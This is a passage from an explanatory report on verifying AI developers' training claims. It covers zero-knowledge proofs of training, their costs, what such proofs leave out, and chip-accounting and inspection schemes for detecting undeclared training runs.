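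Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication, in which every output is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets a regulator check a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds. In each round, the regulator sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula for the part of the sum that remains, which halves each time. A developer who starts with a false total has to keep sending false formulas, and each one agrees with the correct formula for only a handful of the roughly 2^254 random numbers the regulator might send. For formulas of degree 2, the chance of escaping is at most

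20 × 2 / 2^254

which is less than one in 10^74. Developers can also do without a live regulator by calculating the random numbers from a hash of everything sent so far.

Sumcheck alone doesn't keep the numbers secret, so the developer also uses commitments to hide the values it sends. Buyers should check that a product does this, because people in the cryptocurrency industry often call any short proof "zero-knowledge" (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

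Finally, Larkfield has to link the updates by starting each proof from the commitment to the weights that the previous update produced. Checking 500,000 separate proofs would be slow, so researchers combine them. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) stacks the same operation from many updates and proves all of them together. Combining 1,024 updates reduced the proof size from 12 kilobytes per update to about 33 bytes, and the checking time from 6.3 seconds per update to 0.19. Akgül and colleagues use recursion. Because checking a proof is itself a computation, a developer can prove that it checked a group of proofs and found them all valid, then do the same with the resulting proofs until only one is left.

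### The largest models so far

Sanjam Garg and colleagues built the first practical system for zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves that updates to an image-recognition network were computed correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the overhead of both systems.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
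|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Image network, 10.1 million | 882 s per update, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Image network, 3.5 million | 48–328 s per image | 9 kB | 0.01 s |
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | Simple network, 10 million | 0.86 s per update | 33 bytes per update, plus 8.7 kB of commitments | 0.19 s per update |
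| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Add-ons to language models of 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per update, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Add-ons to a language model of unreported size | 17–31 s per update | 4–6 MB for the final proof | Under 0.2 s |

These figures come from different hardware and count different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Kaizen and zkDL handle models of about the same size, yet their times differ a thousandfold. One reason is that Kaizen's network applies each weight at many places in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per parameter. Precision also affects proving time. The range for ZkAudit comes from doubling the scaling factor three times, and each doubling nearly doubled the proving time.

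The largest language models in the table have 13 billion parameters, but Liao and colleagues trained them with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to it. With a common choice of matrix size, LoRA would train only about 3 million numbers for a 13-billion-parameter model. This is still a real achievement because the proof has to cover the calculation through the whole model, but each proof covers only a single update on one example. In the main tests where every weight could change, the models had about 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, lists no proof of a full pre-training run for a large language model.

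The survey also reran the zkLoRA software. With an input of 2,048 tokens, one update to a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to check. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as the update itself, while the system's developers had reported about 1,000 times. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so the higher figures don't come from a competitor.

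Even so, a company could afford to prove a small fine-tuning job. At the slowest speed that Liao and colleagues reported, 1,000 updates would take about 69 hours, or nine days if the software had to redo all the commitments for each update. At $2 per chip-hour, even the nine-day proof would cost less than $450.

Liang and colleagues also work with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their paper has "proof of training" in its title, but their system proves how well finished weights score on text that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights, not how the developer produced them. They estimated the proving time, 131 seconds for the largest model, by adding up times from tests of separate operations. A publisher could use such a proof to learn how well a secret model predicts one of the publisher's novels, but would still face the usual problems of membership inference.

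### From 10 million parameters to a trillion

Suppose a proof takes one second per update for 10 million parameters, roughly what Sun and colleagues achieved. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one update to a trillion-parameter model takes

1 second × 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Proving half a million updates would take one A100, a chip from 2020, about 1,600 years. This figure illustrates the gap and is not a forecast, and some of its assumptions make it too high. Developers could prove different updates in parallel, and 10,000 chips would finish in about two months. Many very large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

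Other assumptions make the estimate far too low. Sun and colleagues trained on 64 small images per update, while Larkfield uses 4 million tokens. The number of examples hardly affected their proving time, probably because the weights greatly outnumbered the intermediate results. With millions of tokens, the intermediate results would dominate. Xia and colleagues saw this start to happen in the 7-billion-parameter model when they raised the input from 64 tokens to 2,048. The time for one part of the proof stayed at about 11.5 seconds for the fixed weights but rose from 6 seconds to 55 for the intermediate results. The network in zkDL also has no attention layers. In the billion-parameter language models that Liang and colleagues tested, one function used in attention took more than half the proving time.

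The measured slowdown gives a better estimate for Larkfield because it scales with the amount of computation. Larkfield's run took 1.44 million chip-hours. If proving takes 5,000 times as long, the proof needs 7.2 billion chip-hours and costs about $14 billion, compared with $2.9 million to repeat the run. This estimate is also rough because the slowdown was measured when training small add-ons on one example at a time.

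Much of the slowdown arises because AI chips get their speed from calculating with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one update to the 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fitted on one chip only because the software handled the layers one at a time.

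### Proved answers about the training data

A publisher can find out whether its novel is in Larkfield's dataset without a proof of every calculation. ZkAudit has a second stage for such questions. After the developer commits to its data and weights, an outsider sends it a program to answer a question about them. The developer runs the program privately, then publishes the answer and a proof that it ran that program on the committed data.

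The publisher's program could count how often any 50 consecutive words from the novel appear in the data. If Larkfield published a count of zero with a valid proof, the publisher could believe it without seeing the data. As with a search inside an enclave, Larkfield couldn't skip any files it had committed to, but the publisher wouldn't have to trust a chip.

A regulator could ask what share of the documents are in Welsh. The program would run an agreed language detector on each document and count the results, so the count would include any mistakes the detector made. To save work, the regulator could draw 10,000 documents at random after Larkfield had made its commitment and estimate the share to within about one percentage point. Sampling wouldn't help the publisher, because its novel might be one document among billions.

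Akgül and colleagues build a similar check into fine-tuning. The developer commits to a list of sources, licences and limits on how much data may come from each source, and the proof covers whether training stayed within those limits.

These questions could become practical to answer long before full proofs of training do, because the computation required depends on the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the question, not on the number of parameters or updates. A text search also needs no gradients. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to 268 million numbers and prove a value calculated from them. At that rate, Larkfield's 2 trillion tokens would take about 960 hours on one processor, or ten hours on 100. The search would add to this, perhaps many times over, but the total would still be far below 7.2 billion chip-hours.

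Without the full proof of training, however, Larkfield needs another way to show that it trained on the data it committed to. A signed record from a trusted chip or a random check of training steps could do that with much less computation.

Every answer also reveals a little about the data. A competitor that could ask about thousands of websites, one at a time, could reconstruct Larkfield's list of sources. Larkfield would probably insist on limiting who could ask and how often.

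### Will proofs become cheap enough?

People who expect proofs of training to need less computation point to proofs of model outputs, which have become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's calculations on 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens a second. In 2026, Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is about 20 times as fast for a model more than twice the size, although Attestable used a newer chip and published the result in a company blog post. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a proof system to DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary processors and predicts that a version for graphics chips will be several orders of magnitude faster.

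Another twentyfold improvement would reduce Larkfield's bill from $14 billion to about $700 million, still around 250 times the cost of training. Special hardware may help, but Xia and colleagues found that speeding up one operation often makes another the bottleneck. One design made sumcheck eight times as fast but the whole proof at most 1.64 times as fast. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, and none on a language model. They made four changes to the zkLLM software, which together reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

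Liu and Sharma consider these proofs too slow for practical use and think that fingerprinting the weights and occasionally repeating training steps are enough. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography, and sampling or trusted hardware for large, continuous workloads. Liu and Sharma have the better case for pre-training at current prices. But their methods require someone to see the data, or to trust a chip or a protected program on the developer's machines, so a developer with very sensitive data may still prefer to pay for a proof.

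Xia and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer makes commitments throughout training and later proves only a random selection of steps. As with repeating steps, proving 300 random steps would usually catch Larkfield if 1% of its steps were false. At a 5,000-fold slowdown, those 300 proofs would cost about $8.6 million, three times as much as the training run. Larkfield would also have to store enough information to prove any step that might be selected. According to Xia and colleagues, the fine-tuning system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* stored between 179 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-parameter model.

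## Training and data that a valid proof can leave out

Suppose proofs of training became cheap and Larkfield published a flawless one. It would show that a declared procedure had turned declared starting weights and declared data into the finished model. It would not show that Larkfield had given a complete account of how it made the model. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A proof of training covers a declared run, which starts from declared weights and uses declared data.
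2. A developer may have done other training, either before that run or separately from it.
3. Some of that other training may be relevant to what the developer claims.

If all three are true, a proof can be valid while the developer's account leaves out something that belongs in it.

### What lies outside the declared run

Many of the systems described earlier take the starting weights as given. Akgül and colleagues begin their proof from a public model, and Liu and Sharma give the verifier the starting weights. Xia and colleagues call fine-tuning the natural starting point for such proofs because it changes so little of the model. But a proof of fine-tuning leaves out the base model's training, which is usually most of the work.

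Developers do plenty of training outside any one run. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's model, and DeepSeek used its R1 models to improve V3. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, points out that companies could publish verifiable records of their large runs and still have trained other models in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of computing power are as described and confirming that there are no undeclared ones.

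Whether the other training matters depends on the claim. If Larkfield says only that it fine-tuned an open model on 10,000 medical questions, a proof of the fine-tuning covers everything it said. If it says that no customer data influenced the model, the base model's history is relevant too.

### Starting from random weights

A proof can leave out much less if it begins with random weights and ends with the weights that customers use. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random number generator. A 256-bit seed holds about as much information as 32 characters of text, which is too little to encode a trained model, so the starting weights couldn't contain the results of earlier training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing zero-knowledge proofs as running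 from the training data and a random seed to the final model.

This reply works well for claims about a model's base and training text. Cursor, for example, could not have left its base model out of such a proof. If Larkfield's committed data did not contain a novel, the publisher would know that Larkfield had not trained this model on the novel's text.

A proof of training works only if it has no breaks. Each stage has to start from exactly the weights the previous stage produced, and someone has to check that customers get the final version. Even an unbroken proof covers only how the weights changed, not how the data was produced, whether the developer had the right to use it, or what the developer learned from models it threw away.

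### Synthetic data from an undisclosed model

Suppose another model wrote 200 billion of Larkfield's 2 trillion training tokens, and Larkfield declares this but not how the other model was trained. The proof still establishes that Larkfield trained on exactly this text. A search of the committed data can also show a publisher whether the text contains passages from its novels.

The publisher can't find out what the other model was trained on. If it was trained on pirated novels, it could pass on their plots and characters without reproducing any of their sentences. The proof would be valid, and the claim "we did not train on these novels" would be literally true, but most readers would want to know about the other model.

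That model needs a training record of its own. If Larkfield trained it, Larkfield could provide a second proof, along with a signed record from trusted hardware showing that this model generated the 200 billion tokens. If it belongs to another company, only that company can supply the training record. The other model may have been trained on a third model's output, so the records have to go back to models trained only on text whose origin someone can check.

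The compute total has a similar gap. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. If Larkfield's model and the model that generated its synthetic data each have 100 billion active parameters, generating the data took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP used in Larkfield's training run. But training the model that generated the data could have taken as much compute as Larkfield's run, or more.

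### A correct fingerprint with a false licence

Suppose a data company sells Larkfield 50,000 novels and says every author has licensed their work for AI training. Larkfield publishes a correct hash of the files, but half the authors never agreed.

The proof establishes which files Larkfield used. A system like the one by Akgül and colleagues would also check those files against the declared licences, but it can only apply the licence information it receives, so a novel labelled "licensed" would pass even if the label were wrong.

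More computation can't solve this, because a licence leaves no trace in the file. Two companies with the same novel will calculate the same hash, even if only one of them has a contract with the author. A reviewer has to read the contracts and check that the seller had the right to grant the licences. It would be better still to pick novels at random and ask their authors or publishers. A false licence would not show that Larkfield had lied, because it may have believed the seller.

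The proof becomes useful once an author shows that Larkfield had no licence for the book. Larkfield could not deny having trained on it, and the author, unlike the writers who sued Meta, would not need a lawsuit to establish that fact.

### A compute total without the discarded runs

Larkfield's proof can also establish that the company's final training run took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the company had first done 300 small experiments and a large run that failed halfway, which together took another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the proved figure.

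As with DeepSeek's cost for V3, the figure is complete if Larkfield labels it "final run", but wrong if Larkfield presents it as the compute used to develop the model. The proof gives a minimum for the total development compute but not a maximum. The weights of a failed run never become part of the finished model, so even a proof that starts from random weights can't show that the run took place.

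To check the larger total, a verifier needs records of what all of Larkfield's chips, including rented ones, did during the whole development period. Invoices and interviews can help, but they can't rule out chips the verifier doesn't know about.

### Shavit's scheme for accounting for chips

Shavit designed the best-known scheme for finding undeclared training, with governments in mind as the verifiers. It would work as follows:

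1. Governments track advanced AI chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the kind needed.
2. At random times, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a hash of them.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints, and gives the verifier a hash of the transcript.
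4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each logged hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it.
6. The two sides check the transcript on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, by repeating parts of the training. The verifier learns whether the run followed the rules but doesn't see the data or weights.

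An inspection can reveal an undeclared run only if the chosen chip took part in it and saved a copy of the weights at some point. For a run that lasts one inspection period, the chance is about

(chips in the run / all the developer's chips) × (1 − e^(−f × days))

where f is the average number of copies a chip saves per day. Shavit suggests one copy every ten days, so a chip that took part in a 30-day run has a 95% chance of having saved one. If the run used 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, about 240 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding it.

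Catching smaller runs takes far more inspections. Shavit calculates that a developer with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 3,000 inspections a year for the same chance of catching a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the number rises to 24,300. Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

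The scheme requires transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because an inspector can't tell from a fragment of weights the size of the run it came from. This is extra work for a government that cares only about large runs, but checking Larkfield's compute total requires it. Larkfield would have to keep transcripts of its failed run and experiments too, although inspectors would probably not notice if it left out a small run.

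Shavit presents this as a design with several unsolved problems. Nobody has a proven way to detect every false transcript. The chips' software also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt for now. The guarantee would then cover only the monitored chips, so the original gap would be smaller but would still exist.

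### Later proposals

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a less direct form of accounting. Both work at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and a verifier would check the entries. The data centre would then show that the chip-hours not accounted for in the register are too few for a prohibited run.

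This method, like an auditor's comparison of logs with invoices, can find a large missing run but not a small missing dataset. Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months. They say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. Larkfield would therefore need a proof that starts from random weights to show that its list of data was complete, and chip accounting to show that its compute total was complete.

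Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A dishonest developer would have to defeat all six. They think the three sources that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but developers could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers solve several hard problems.

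Harack, Trager and colleagues in Oxford judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody can verify rules on data centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. They prefer adding new devices outside the chips to building new features into them, because engineers might build and install the devices within months, while new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all chips. States would also have to build a neutral data centre where they could run tests on secret data without either side seeing it.

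In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI's Cankaya proposes fitting network taps to existing clusters. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and the verifier could later ask the developer to account for a random sample. Cankaya considers a model's total training FLOP too coarse a measure to reveal secret development and wants evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips do.

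*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) combines network taps with proofs. The developer first commits to its model design, data and starting weights, then proves one training step on examples that an auditor picks at random. During training, it publishes hashes of its intermediate results, and the auditor can demand a proof for any step. The developer then repeats that step on its own chips. The proof covers only a random sample of the results, so it takes far less computation than the proofs in the previous section. Each proof also includes a running count of FLOP that can't exceed a limit set at the start.

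That limit would make it very hard for a developer to understate the compute used in one run, but it would not cover the discarded runs. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, so it could not yet cover DeepSeek's V3 or R1. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights. They say nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. They are presumably referring to proofs for the arithmetic that AI chips actually use, since earlier systems have proved backpropagation for larger models with simplified numbers.

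Another option is counters inside the chips that would record every operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews them and cites ratings that put the technology at a low level of readiness, with no working prototypes.

| Proposal | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs and inspections (Shavit) | About 232 inspectors worldwide | None given |
| Secure processors added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | None given | Under two years to design and test; simple inspections could start at once |
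| Devices outside the chips and a neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Major investment | Perhaps months for the devices, a few years for the whole scheme |
| Network taps (Cankaya) | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Target of weeks or months |
| Network taps with proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 2% to 10% of the training cost | About three years to a usable proof of concept |
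| FLOP counters inside chips (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | None given | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread |

Nobody has tested any of these schemes on a large commercial cluster. Cankaya's figures are goals rather than forecasts, and the three-year figure for network taps with proofs depends on solving the open problems. The entry for simple inspections is the most believable, because inspectors already know how to count equipment and install cameras.

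### Privacy and trade secrets

A developer might reasonably refuse to let a rival government, or even its own, record what its chips do. The designers reply that the verifier would receive only hashes and test results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an auditor to learn little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* looks for a property that distinguishes serving users from training a leading model, so that a data centre could show, without revealing confidential information, that it was not training one.

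These replies would answer much of the objection if the equipment worked as planned. But the neutral data centre doesn't exist yet, and it would hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to very large clusters, which protects small developers but leaves their training claims unchecked.

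### Chips outside the count

A chip register can't show that a developer's account is complete if the developer has unregistered chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the effectiveness of monitoring depends on how much of the total chip stock it covers. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, doesn't cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

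Shavit replies that older chips will matter less as newer ones get faster, and that consumer cards are inefficient for large runs because they exchange data much more slowly. The unmonitored chips would still set a minimum size for the runs the scheme could detect. Governments could soon start reducing the number of unmonitored chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers only checks governments could introduce within about a year.

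Better tracking would help in the dispute over DeepSeek's hardware. If Blackwell chips went missing from a directory like Shavit's, their last registered owner would have to explain where they went. A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. As with attestation, this works only while the chip's secret key is safe.

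### Falling compute needs

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a run that matters may eventually be too small for inspectors to find. Verifiers could lower their threshold, but by Shavit's figures, catching a run one eighth the size takes about eight times as many inspections. Harack and colleagues assume that methods will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, so they include small sites in their plans. A stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have AI chips switched off wherever inspectors could not adequately verify their use.

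This objection is less serious for most training claims than for a treaty. A government that fears a dangerous model has to find it even if training it took very little compute. Someone checking Larkfield's total can tolerate a few missing experiments, since an omission of 1% barely changes the figure. The objection is more serious for claims that a company never did something, such as training on customer data, because a very small run could make them false.
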